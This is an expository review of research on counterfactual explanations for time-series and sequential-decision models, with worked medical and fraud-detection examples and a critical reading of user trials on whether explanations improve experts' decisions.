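In *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2026) tried to make counterfactuals match how physiotherapists think. Their data came from 31 patients with knee conditions, who did squats, seated knee extensions and walking exercises. Each exercise had a correct form and two typical errors. Eight sensors on the legs measured acceleration and rotation in three directions, giving 48 channels. For each faulty repetition, they searched for a changed recording that the network would classify as correct.

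An existing method, M-CELS, blends the faulty recording $X$ with the nearest correct one, $X_{\text{guide}}$:

$$X' = X\odot(1-M) + X_{\text{guide}}\odot M$$

$M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every cell, the symbol $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell, and the search adjusts $M$. The result often changes a little in many channels. Chukwu and colleagues therefore sorted the channels into 16 groups, such as rotation at the right hamstring. They gave each group a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all of the group's values in $M$. A gate near zero leaves the whole group unchanged. The search then minimises:

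$$L = w_1L_{\text{target}}+w_2L_{\text{sparsity}}+w_3L_{\text{smooth}}+w_4L_{\text{gates}}$$

The four terms penalise low confidence in the correct form, a large total amount of blending, abrupt changes in $M$ over time, and open or half-open gates. The search raises $w_1$ while the network's confidence is too low. Once it is high enough, the search lowers $w_1$ and puts more weight on sparsity and smoothness. No term measures plausibility directly, so how realistic the changed history is depends on the guide.

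On 150 faulty repetitions, the best version with gates compared with M-CELS as follows:

| Measure | M-CELS | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| Groups changed, out of 16 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Channels changed, out of 48 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Average confidence in the correct form | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| Distance from the original | 45.8 | 50.8 |

The gates made the explanations more compact but moved them further from the original and lowered the network's confidence. The gain in success was seven repetitions, in an experiment with a single random seed. A stricter version changed only 5.2 groups and succeeded in 88.7 per cent of cases. No physiotherapist or patient tried the explanations.

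The paper nevertheless presents the results as advice about muscles, for example that patients should tense the hamstring less when they extend the knee. The dataset includes recordings of muscle activity, but the study used only the movement data, so a changed reading from the sensor on the hamstring doesn't show that the muscle should work less.

### Changes that nobody can carry out

The same researchers had warned against this kind of interpretation in their December 2025 paper. Their example is an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes understand their blood sugar. A counterfactual might lower the noon reading and leave the rest of the day unchanged, which a patient can't do. A smaller lunch would also change the readings that follow, and the classifier might then give a different output from the one in the counterfactual. Chukwu and colleagues suggest changing the series at one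 point, modelling the effect on everything after it, and only then running the classifier.

A contrastive explanation compares the real input with one that would have got another output, while a recommendation names actions that would bring that output about. The search for an explanation minimises the distance between the two series, but the search for a recommendation has to minimise the burden of the actions and needs a causal model of their effects. A patient can walk more but can't edit a heart trace, and a small distance between two traces doesn't mean that any treatment would turn one into the other.

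### The noise test

Chukwu and colleagues also argue that a recommendation should hold up under imperfect measurement and execution. They tested four methods, Native Guide, TSEvo, CoMTE and AB-CF, on three heartbeat datasets and one epilepsy dataset. CoMTE copies whole channels from a real case, and AB-CF replaces a few stretches it rates as important. They trained a network on each dataset, drew 100 test cases from each and used every method to generate one counterfactual per case. Native Guide handles only one channel, so they did not use it on the epilepsy data, which has three.

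They then added random noise to the original series and to the valid counterfactuals and ran the network again:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x+\epsilon\cdot\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_x)$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the series, and $\epsilon$ ran from 0 to 1.2. At 0.2 the noise is a fifth of the signal's normal variation, and at 1.2 it is larger than that variation. A series passed if the network's output stayed the same.

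The paper describes one set of heartbeats, ECG200, in detail. At a noise level of 0.2, the network's confidence hardly changed for the originals but shifted noticeably for the counterfactuals, though least for CoMTE's. (A table in the appendix shows the opposite, apparently because two of its columns are swapped.) At 0.4, fewer than 40 per cent of the counterfactuals from TSEvo and Native Guide still got the same output from the network, whereas more than 65 per cent of the originals did even at 1.2. AB-CF's results also worsened quickly and CoMTE's more slowly, but the originals were more robust than the counterfactuals for all four methods.

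The paper's other figures for ECG200 help to explain the differences. Averaged over both directions of change, they are:

| Method | Valid counterfactuals for 100 cases | Readings changed | Confidence compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 90 | Nearly all | +0.01 |
| AB-CF | 60 | 55% | −0.19 |
| Native Guide | 72 | 44% | −0.26 |
| TSEvo | 90 | 27% | −0.43 |

The fewer readings a method changed, the less confident the network was in its classification of the counterfactual. With two classes, confidence in the chosen class can't fall below 0.5, so an average drop of 0.43 puts TSEvo's counterfactuals very close to the decision boundary. A search for the closest change ends at that boundary, as it does in a decision tree. CoMTE avoided low confidence by replacing the entire heartbeat, but a change that large explains very little.

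The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair. The originals were a random sample, and most of them probably lay well inside their class, while the search had placed the counterfactuals at the edge of theirs. A better test would have included originals that the network was equally unsure about. TSEvo might also have done better if the researchers hadn't limited its search to save computing time.

Noise at 0.4 would make a heartbeat trace visibly ragged. Mozolewski and colleagues added noise of only 1 to 5 per cent of the signal's standard deviation, and over 99 per cent of their counterfactuals kept their output. The two results don't conflict, because the noise levels and methods are so different. Neither study used the actual measurement error of a heart monitor, which a hospital would need to know.

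Stability also depended on the direction of the change between the two classes, so patients in one class could get less reliable explanations than patients in the other.

### Describing the model without advising anyone

A counterfactual can describe the model without telling anyone what to do, which is the best reply to the objection about interventions. Chukwu and colleagues accept this use, mentioning a physician who wants to see which heart pattern would have led to another diagnosis and a developer who is studying the model's confidence. Both can learn from the changed trace even if nobody could produce it. Likewise, it is useful for a fraud analyst to know that a transfer of 500 euros would have caused no alert, even though she isn't advising anyone on how to avoid one.

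The reply answers the intervention problem, but it doesn't justify using an impossible history, and it answers only part of the noise problem. A fragile counterfactual is still true of the exact series that the model processed. It doesn't show that the model would have called any heartbeat of that shape normal, which is what a clinician will usually want to know.

The bank knows the exact amount and time of every transfer, so account histories have little measurement noise. The analyst can try nearby values instead. If the model gives a score of 0.44 for a transfer of 500 euros and 0.51 for one of 600, the claim "a smaller transfer would have caused no alert" is too broad.

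### Accepting or rejecting a changed history

The checks below apply to any series counterfactual. The last column shows the result for the 500-euro transfer.

| Check | Reject if | 500-euro transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original model, in the version that gave the output | The output doesn't change | 0.44, no alert |
| Undo the changes one at a time and in groups | The output still differs without some of them | Only one change |
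| Ask someone who knows the field whether it could have happened | Values, order or joins between borrowed parts are unrealistic | An ordinary amount |
| Try nearby values, or add noise as large as the real measurement error | Small variations often bring back the original output | No alert at 450 or 550 euros |
| Read the wording | It gives advice without evidence of what the action would do | Describes the model only |

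If a candidate includes unnecessary changes, the analyst can remove them and test it again. If the candidate fails another check, she can try the next one or another method. An acceptable counterfactual may exist even if a search fails. On the same heartbeat data, for example, AB-CF found valid counterfactuals for 60% of cases and CoMTE for 90%. For the fraud alert, she can write that if the transfer had been 500 euros and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have scored the account 0.44 and raised no alert.

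## Asking what a different sequence of actions would have done

The counterfactuals so far describe how the bank's model would have responded to a different history. If the analyst releases the account after one phone call and a thief takes the money, the bank may also want to know whether different actions would have prevented the loss. Blocking the account would have prevented it, because no transfer can leave a blocked account. It is much harder to say whether a second phone call an hour later would have reached the real customer. The fraud model has no information about that, so the bank needs a causal model, which describes how each action affects what happens next.

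Medical malpractice cases raise the same kind of question. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a court can find a doctor at fault only if proper care would have prevented the injury. Most research on the problem uses medical examples or simple games, so a patient is a better first example than a bank account.

### States, actions and probabilities

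The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, such as a patient's condition, and someone takes an action. The probability of each possible next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and the action. Each step earns a reward, a number that measures how good the step was, and the outcome is the sum of the rewards.

Suppose treatment A worsens 40 per cent of patients with a certain condition and treatment B worsens 20 per cent. A doctor gives A and the patient worsens. Would he also have worsened under B? A new patient with this condition would have a 20 per cent chance of worsening under B. But this patient's worsening under A is evidence that he may be frailer than average, in which case B would have been riskier for him too.

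### Holding the noise fixed

Oberst and Sontag treat everything that affects the patient but isn't in the record as random noise. Together, the noise and the action determine the next state. To compute a counterfactual, they find the noise values that fit what happened, replace the action, and work out the next state with the same noise.

Their Gumbel-max model gives each possible next state $s$ its own noise value $g_s$, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest total occurs:

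$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\bigl\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+g_s\bigr\}$$

The Gumbel distribution has the convenient property that each state then occurs exactly as often as its transition probability requires. Here are two noise draws that both fit a patient who worsened under A, with the totals for "worse" and "stable" in brackets:

| Noise for "worse" | Noise for "stable" | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
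| 1.5 | 0.5 | worse (0.58 against −0.01) | stable (−0.11 against 0.28) |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | worse (1.58 against −0.01) | worse (0.89 against 0.28) |

Under A, a patient worsens if the first noise value exceeds the second by more than 0.41, which happens in 40 per cent of draws. Under B, the gap has to exceed 1.39, which happens in 20 per cent. Every draw that leads to worsening under B therefore also does so under A. This patient worsened under A, so the model puts the probability of worsening under B at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, rather than the 0.2 it would give without that observation.

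### What the data cannot settle

The hospital's figures don't force this answer. Each patient belongs to one of four types, depending on how he would respond to each treatment, and many mixtures of types produce the same 40 and 20 per cent:

| Type of patient | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsens under both treatments | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Worsens only under A | 40% | 32% | 20% |
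| Worsens only under B | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Worsens under neither | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Chance that a patient who worsened under A would also have worsened under B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Mixtures of the two give all the values between 0 and 0.5. A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range, even if it gave the transition probabilities exactly, because each patient gets only one treatment at a time and nobody sees how that patient would have responded to the other.

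The Gumbel-max model gives the third mixture. Oberst and Sontag defend it with a property they call counterfactual stability, which allows a different outcome to replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. With two possible outcomes, this implies that B never harms a patient whom A would have left stable. That is believable if B is a lower dose of the same drug, but less so if B is a different drug with its own side effects.

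Causal models can give completely different answers when there are more than two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes in which the second one occurred. Under a different action, one model assigns probability 1 to the third outcome and another assigns probability 1 to the fourth, although both reproduce the same transition probabilities. Stability, an assumption that cannot be tested with any data, rules out the first model because the new action made the third outcome less likely and left the probability of the second unchanged.

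In every mixture, this patient had at least an even chance of avoiding the deterioration under B. A reviewer could report this minimum without choosing a causal model, provided the figures of 40 and 20 per cent are right for patients like him.

### Searching for the best few changes

The number of alternative action sequences grows quickly with the number of decisions. Over 20 steps with ten possible actions each, there are more than 600 trillion ways to change exactly ten actions. Tsirtsis and colleagues limit the search to sequences that differ from the real one in at most *k* actions, and find the best of these without listing them all.

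Suppose the doctor made two weekly decisions. The chance of being worse at the end of a week depends on the patient's condition at its start:

| Condition at the start of the week | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40% | 20% |
| Worse | 50% | 40% |

The patient was stable at first, received A in both weeks, became worse in the first and stayed worse in the second. The method first replaces these probabilities with counterfactual ones that take account of what happened. For the first week, B would have made him worse with a probability of 0.5, as before. For the second week, the observed result had a probability of 0.5, so the other probabilities are divided by 0.5. B would have left him worse with a probability of 0.8. If he had been stable at the start of that week, he would have become worse with a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B.

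Next, the method works backwards from the last decision. For each condition, and for each number of changes still allowed, it finds the best chance of ending up stable:

| Condition at the start of week 2 | No changes left | One change left |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worse | 0 | 0.2 |

The zero is there because the same patient, with the same treatment and the same noise, must have the same result. The method can now compare the choices in week 1. If only one action may change, switching to B in week 1 gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. Switching in week 2 instead gives 0.2, so the best single change is in week 2. If both actions may change, B in both weeks gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

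For longer histories the same comparison takes this form:

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Bigl\{R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \max_{a'\neq a}\Bigl[R(s,a')+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a')\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $h$ is the best expected total reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left, $a$ is the action actually taken at that step, $R$ is the reward and $\tilde P$ is the counterfactual probability. The first part keeps the actual action, and the second uses one change to take a different one. This is dynamic programming, which solves each smaller problem once and reuses the result. For 20 states, ten actions, 20 steps and ten changes, it takes on the order of 800,000 elementary operations.

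The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the patient might have reached. A fixed list of actions wouldn't work because nobody knows what condition the patient would have been in by week 2 after a switch to B in week 1. A reviewer who wants a concrete example has to sample one possible course at a time, and the policy may change different actions in different samples.

### Tests on artificial and therapy data

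Tsirtsis and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial process with 20 states, ten actions and 20 steps. The simulated decision-maker chose the best action 95 per cent of the time and a random other action the rest of the time. In 500 simulated histories, the alternatives always had a better expected outcome than the real sequence, and raising *k*, the number of changes allowed, increased the gain. This result is partly guaranteed, because the search can always repeat the real actions and so can never do worse. More usefully, they found that in a more random process the relative gain was larger, but the number of different alternative sequences grew rapidly with *k*. They recommend keeping *k* small so that a reviewer does not have too many alternatives to read.

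The real data came from a clinical trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for mild to moderate depression. The analysis used data from 73 patients who each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of symptoms on five levels, the action was the topic the therapist chose for the session, and the reward ran from 1 for the most severe level to 5 for the least. Changing up to three topics improved the expected outcome by more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients.

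The gain for one patient was 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes clustered at three points in the treatment, the first when the patient had begun to get worse again after a partial recovery. The method often replaced work on changing thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because severely depressed patients find it very hard to work on their thoughts.

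Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect, but there may have been too little data to reveal better ones. The method estimates probabilities for every combination of severity and topic from at most 1,460 sessions, and its five levels of severity leave out most of what a therapist sees. It also assumes that nothing outside the record influenced both the choice of topic and the patient's progress. If therapists turned to behavioural activation when a patient already seemed more energetic, the model would attribute to the topic an improvement that would have happened anyway. One expert's approval of one recommendation is weak evidence, especially since ordinary clinical practice could have led her to expect that recommendation.

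### Measurements on a continuous scale

Blood pressure and temperature are continuous, so dividing them into five levels is artificial. *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (Tsirtsis, 2025) extends the method to continuous states by using models in which the noise can be calculated exactly from the observed result. Suppose a model predicts a blood pressure of 90 after the treatment given, but the real value is 84, so the noise is −6. If the model predicts 100 for another treatment, the counterfactual value is 100 − 6 = 94.

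Every alternative sequence now has one definite result, so the search can return a single list of actions. But finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Tsirtsis uses A*, a search procedure that sets aside any partial sequence that can't beat the best one, even on an optimistic estimate. It always finds the best sequence if similar patients respond similarly to the same treatment. The search was fast in tests on intensive-care records.

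The definite answer of 94 depends on causal assumptions just as much as the probability of 0.5 does, though it can look more trustworthy. Tsirtsis cites a proof that models of this general kind can fit unlimited data equally well and still give different counterfactual answers. He avoids the problem in his experiments by giving each measurement a separate noise value, an assumption that a clinician might well question for blood pressure and heart rate.

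### Allowing for every causal model

Another response is to report the whole range of answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any causal model allows. For the patient who worsened under A, the range is 0 to 0.5. Such ranges become very wide over many steps, so the researchers narrow them with two assumptions. One is stability, which they apply only to the outcome that occurred. The other is that, compared with a new patient, the observed outcome should be no less likely in the alternative course, and a possible outcome that did not occur should be no more likely. The patient's range then shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.5.

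The Gumbel-max model can violate the second assumption. In one example, it assigns a probability of 65 per cent to a state that would normally follow with a probability of 60 per cent, even though that state could have occurred in the actual course of events and didn't.

Lally and colleagues then look for the actions with the best worst case over all the remaining causal models. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their actions had an average worst-case value of 1,660, against −85 for actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model, and they also did better in the other four test settings. These results are unsurprising, because their method optimises exactly this measure. On one very bad sepsis history, the Gumbel-max actions did better on average over the sampled causal models. A reviewer should prefer the cautious answer if she wants to claim that another treatment would have helped, because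 that claim should hold in the worst case too.

The transition probabilities are usually also estimates. If the hospital's 40 and 20 per cent come from 100 patients on each treatment, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 30 to 50 per cent for A and 13 to 29 per cent for B. The highest possible chance that the patient would also have worsened under B then rises from 0.5 to 29/30, and the reviewer can no longer say that he had at least an even chance of not worsening under B.

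In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) look for the smallest number of changes to the actions taken that would have reached a chosen target under every causal model and every set of probabilities within the confidence intervals. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. In one game, a figure crossing a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most alternative paths, but none of those paths reached the goal. With two changes, over 60 per cent did. Reviewers who report that one different decision would have been enough therefore need to specify which outcome it would have achieved.

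These experiments estimated their probabilities from 100,000 simulated histories. With a data set as small as the therapy trial's, the intervals would be far wider, and the method might not find a small set of changes that was certain to help.

### Explaining what a trained agent would do

Sometimes the decision-maker is itself a program, such as a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If a hospital's agent recommends one drug, a doctor may want to know what the patient's condition would have to be for it to recommend another. This is again a question about the program, but it differs from the earlier searches because each situation the agent faces follows from the one before. A patient ten years younger with the same vital signs may be very close in the data, but no treatment can make the current patient ten years younger.

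Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sets five requirements for a counterfactual state. It has to be valid, meaning that the agent would act differently in it, and it has to be plausible. It should be reachable from the real situation through the agent's actions, and recent, meaning that few steps separate the two. Finally, the outcomes of those actions should be certain, because a state one step away that depends on luck may take longer to reach, on average, than one three reliable steps away. Her method, RACCER, searches for states that meet these requirements well, using either a tree of possible actions or the kind of evolutionary search used for time series.

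In a user study, people learned about an agent in a grid game from examples of situations where it would have acted differently. Those who saw RACCER's examples understood the agent better than those who saw examples from an existing method. Gajcin also tested semifactuals, which show a changed situation in which the outcome stays the same, such as "more rain would not have made the fruit heavier". Users rated these highly, but they had no significant effect on users' understanding of the agent. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation works. The game had simple rules, and RACCER had trouble with the number of possible actions in a larger simulation of a bike-sharing system, so the result is weak evidence about doctors and treatment recommendations.

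### Reviewing a case

A hospital that reviews past treatment has more records than anyone can read. Tsirtsis notes that people looking back on a series of decisions tend to focus on a few recent ones. A search over action sequences can direct reviewers to an earlier week, or identify the patients for whom different choices might have mattered most.

Oberst and Sontag had this use in mind, and their own test shows why someone still has to read the records. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients treated by a nearly ideal doctor, removed blood sugar and diabetes status from the data, and trained an agent on the rest. The agent was much worse than the doctor, but both standard evaluation methods and the counterfactuals rated it better. About 10 per cent of the patients died under the doctor but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the agent. For one of these patients, the agent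 would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no blood sugar data, a mistake that a doctor reading the chart would have seen at once.

Even with a perfect model, the best action in hindsight can differ from the best decision at the time. Suppose drug C cures 80 per cent of patients and causes a reaction in the other 20 per cent that forces the doctor to stop. Drug D cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. A doctor chooses C, and the patient has the reaction. With the noise held fixed, C would certainly fail again, but under the Gumbel-max model D would have cured this patient with probability 0.39. A search for a better action will therefore return D, even though the doctor was right to choose C, because she couldn't know that this patient would react to it. Lally and colleagues give a similar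 example, in which one action is the best choice beforehand in every state, but another would have been better given the history that occurred.

A fair review therefore needs a second calculation that uses only what the doctor knew when she decided. For the patient with two weeks of treatment, both calculations favour B in the second week, since it leaves 40 per cent of such patients worse, compared with 50 per cent for A. The reviewer therefore has reason to ask why the doctor continued with A, though she may have a good answer that isn't in the data, such as an allergy. For drugs C and D, only the hindsight calculation favours the alternative, which is no grounds for criticising the doctor.

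A committee that examines only deaths will find apparent mistakes in most of them, because the search will find some alternative with an equal or better expected outcome for every history. Lally and colleagues' 2026 method can also take a history that ended well and find the fewest changes that would have made it end badly. A committee could use this to find patients who recovered after a risky decision, and judge those decisions by the same standard as decisions that were followed by a death.

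## Testing whether explanations improve expert decisions

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping anyone decide better. For example, a fraud analyst may read that a password change contributed 0.342 to the model's score and still block an honest customer. Testing whether explanations help requires a trial in which experts decide some cases with explanations and similar cases without them. In most such trials with fraud analysts and hospital doctors, explanations made little or no difference to accuracy, although they often made the experts more confident.

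### Designing a fair test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, list what a credible trial needs: the real task, real data, the people who normally do the work, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. Many studies use a substitute task instead, such as asking volunteers to predict the model's output from an explanation. Fraud analysts never have to do this, because they can already see the model's score. The paper cites an experiment in which success at predicting the model's output did not show how well explanations would help people with real decisions.

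To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers compare at least three conditions: the case data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with both the score and an explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. Comparing only the first and third conditions would have shown a gain of six points, but only 0.8 of a point came with the explanation, and that could easily have been chance.

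Assigning cases to the arms at random prevents one arm from getting the easier ones. The order of the arms should also be randomized, because people get faster with practice. If every analyst sees the explanations last, a gain in speed may come only from practice.

Researchers usually measure accuracy, decision time and confidence. They should also measure appropriate reliance, which means following a recommendation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

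### Why agreement with the model is a poor measure

Some studies count how often experts agree with the model and treat a rise as a success. Suppose analysts review 100 cases in each arm of a trial, and the model's recommendation is right in 70 and wrong in 30:

| Arm | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
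| Score only | 56 of 70 | 14 of 30 | 70% | 72% |
| Score and explanation A | 66 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 90% | 72% |
| Score and explanation B | 63 of 70 | 7 of 30 | 70% | 86% |

Explanation A raises agreement by 20 points but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the analysts follow ten more right recommendations and ten more wrong ones. Explanation B raises accuracy by 14 points without changing agreement. A trial should therefore report both how often experts follow right recommendations and how often they override wrong ones. These rates are 80 and 53 per cent with the score alone, 94 and 20 per cent with A, and 90 and 77 per cent with B.

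An expert may also agree with a recommendation that she would have reached by herself. Recording her decision before and after she sees the recommendation avoids counting this agreement as influence. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation with a mix of safe and unsafe recommendations, doctors prescribed before seeing the system's suggestion and then changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, and the procedure differs from the usual work of a fraud analyst, who normally sees the score from the start.

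Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations were right. A bank usually finds out whether a payment was fraudulent, but a hospital may never learn whether another dose would have been better. Researchers can instead rely on the judgement of other experts. For the simulation in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, three doctors designed six cases and labelled the recommendations safe or unsafe. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93 per cent of the labels.

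### The first fraud trial

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had scores in the range where the model was uncertain. The model was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and it used a fixed list of 111 features. The explanations showed the six features with the largest attributions, calculated by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for tree models. Several of the researchers worked at Feedzai, the company that publishes TimeSHAP.

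| Arm | Reviews | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster but less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but none of the explanation arms differed significantly in accuracy from the score alone. Jesus and colleagues had planned the sample to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 60 per cent would require about 1,500 reviews per arm.

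The analysts rated TreeInterpreter's explanations most favourably, but were slightly less accurate when using them than when using the other two types. On a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed, they agreed with one another most often when they saw LIME's explanations. This agreement does not show that their decisions were correct, and it may have arisen because LIME listed the same feature in 90 per cent of cases.

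The researchers had also selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, a higher share than in the analysts' normal work. The analysts approved most of the payments, including at least 64 per cent of the fraudulent ones in every arm. Approving most payments lowers accuracy far more when half are fraudulent than it does at normal rates.

### A second trial with a changed design

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts again, on payments they had not seen before. This time 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, which matches the real rate in the range that analysts review. The analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each arm had 500 payments. The researchers added two arms with dummy explanations to test whether the content of the real ones helped. One arm's explanations listed features picked at random, and the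 other's listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The second trial's main measure was money. The researchers estimated that blocking a legitimate payment costs the retailer 0.8 times its value on average, since the customer may pay another way or may never return. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value. A legitimate payment that goes through is worth four times its value, including future purchases. The percentage of possible revenue lost, which they call percent dollar regret, is then:

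$$\text{PDR}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of legitimate payments blocked}+3\times\text{value of fraudulent payments approved}}{4\times\text{value of all legitimate payments}}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews ten legitimate payments and two fraudulent ones, each of 100 dollars. If she blocks one legitimate payment and approves one fraudulent one, the loss is (80 + 300)/4,000, or 9.5 per cent. The two mistakes count equally towards accuracy, but approving the fraudulent payment adds almost four times as much to the loss.

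| Arm | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
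| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. It hardly changed the money lost, because they blocked fewer legitimate payments but caught no more fraud. Adding explanations slowed them down and did not significantly improve any measure. The dummy explanations gave much the same results as the real ones.

The explanations raised the analysts' confidence. The analysts said they were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. Yet they passed payments to a senior colleague about as often as before. They also gave the dummy explanations low ratings, but the poor quality of these explanations made no clear difference to their decisions.

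Part of the time saved by the score was estimated, because the researchers added 600 seconds for every payment passed to a senior colleague. If the average times include this addition, as the paper implies, it accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Even without it, the analysts' own reviews took somewhat longer with explanations than with the score alone.

An arm of 500 payments contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49 per cent of the frauds with the score and about 39 per cent with explanations, a gap that could be due to chance. The trial therefore can't rule out either that explanations made the analysts miss more fraud or that they helped modestly.

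### Why the two trials disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the share of fraud and the choice of measure. Analysts who expect little fraud will do badly on a sample that is half fraud, whatever information they are shown. Accuracy is also hard to compare between the trials, because approving every payment would have been right about half the time in the first and about 85 per cent of the time in the second. The second figure is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any arm.

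Neither trial showed that explanations made analysts more accurate than the score alone did. The second paper says the first trial found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The trials do conflict on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

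The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Both trials also ran their stages in a fixed order, first the data, then the score, then the explanations. In the second trial, the SHAP arm came first among the explanations and the dummy arms came last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the dummies.

### An audit of eight Shapley formulations

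*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger experiment that mixed the conditions at random. It compared eight formulations of Shapley values, which differ in the values they use for absent features. The 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud.

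Each participant saw a score and, except in the control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. The layout was always the same. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.58, for example, turns an even chance of reporting higher confidence into a 61 per cent chance. The comparison for accuracy and confidence is with no explanation, and for clarity it is with the average explanation:

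| Values used for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value drawn separately from real cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the features kept | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
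| A counterfactual found by search | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No formulation reliably changed accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence: averages, values consistent with the features that were kept, and counterfactuals found by search. TimeSHAP's usual baseline is an average event, so the second row is the closest match to the attributions in the worked case. People who saw explanations based on averages were more confident but about as accurate as people who saw none.

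The accuracy figures are still imprecise. The formulation with the best result had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation could therefore be right anywhere from 71 to 84 per cent of the time with one. The experiment gives no reason to expect an improvement, though it doesn't show that every formulation is useless.

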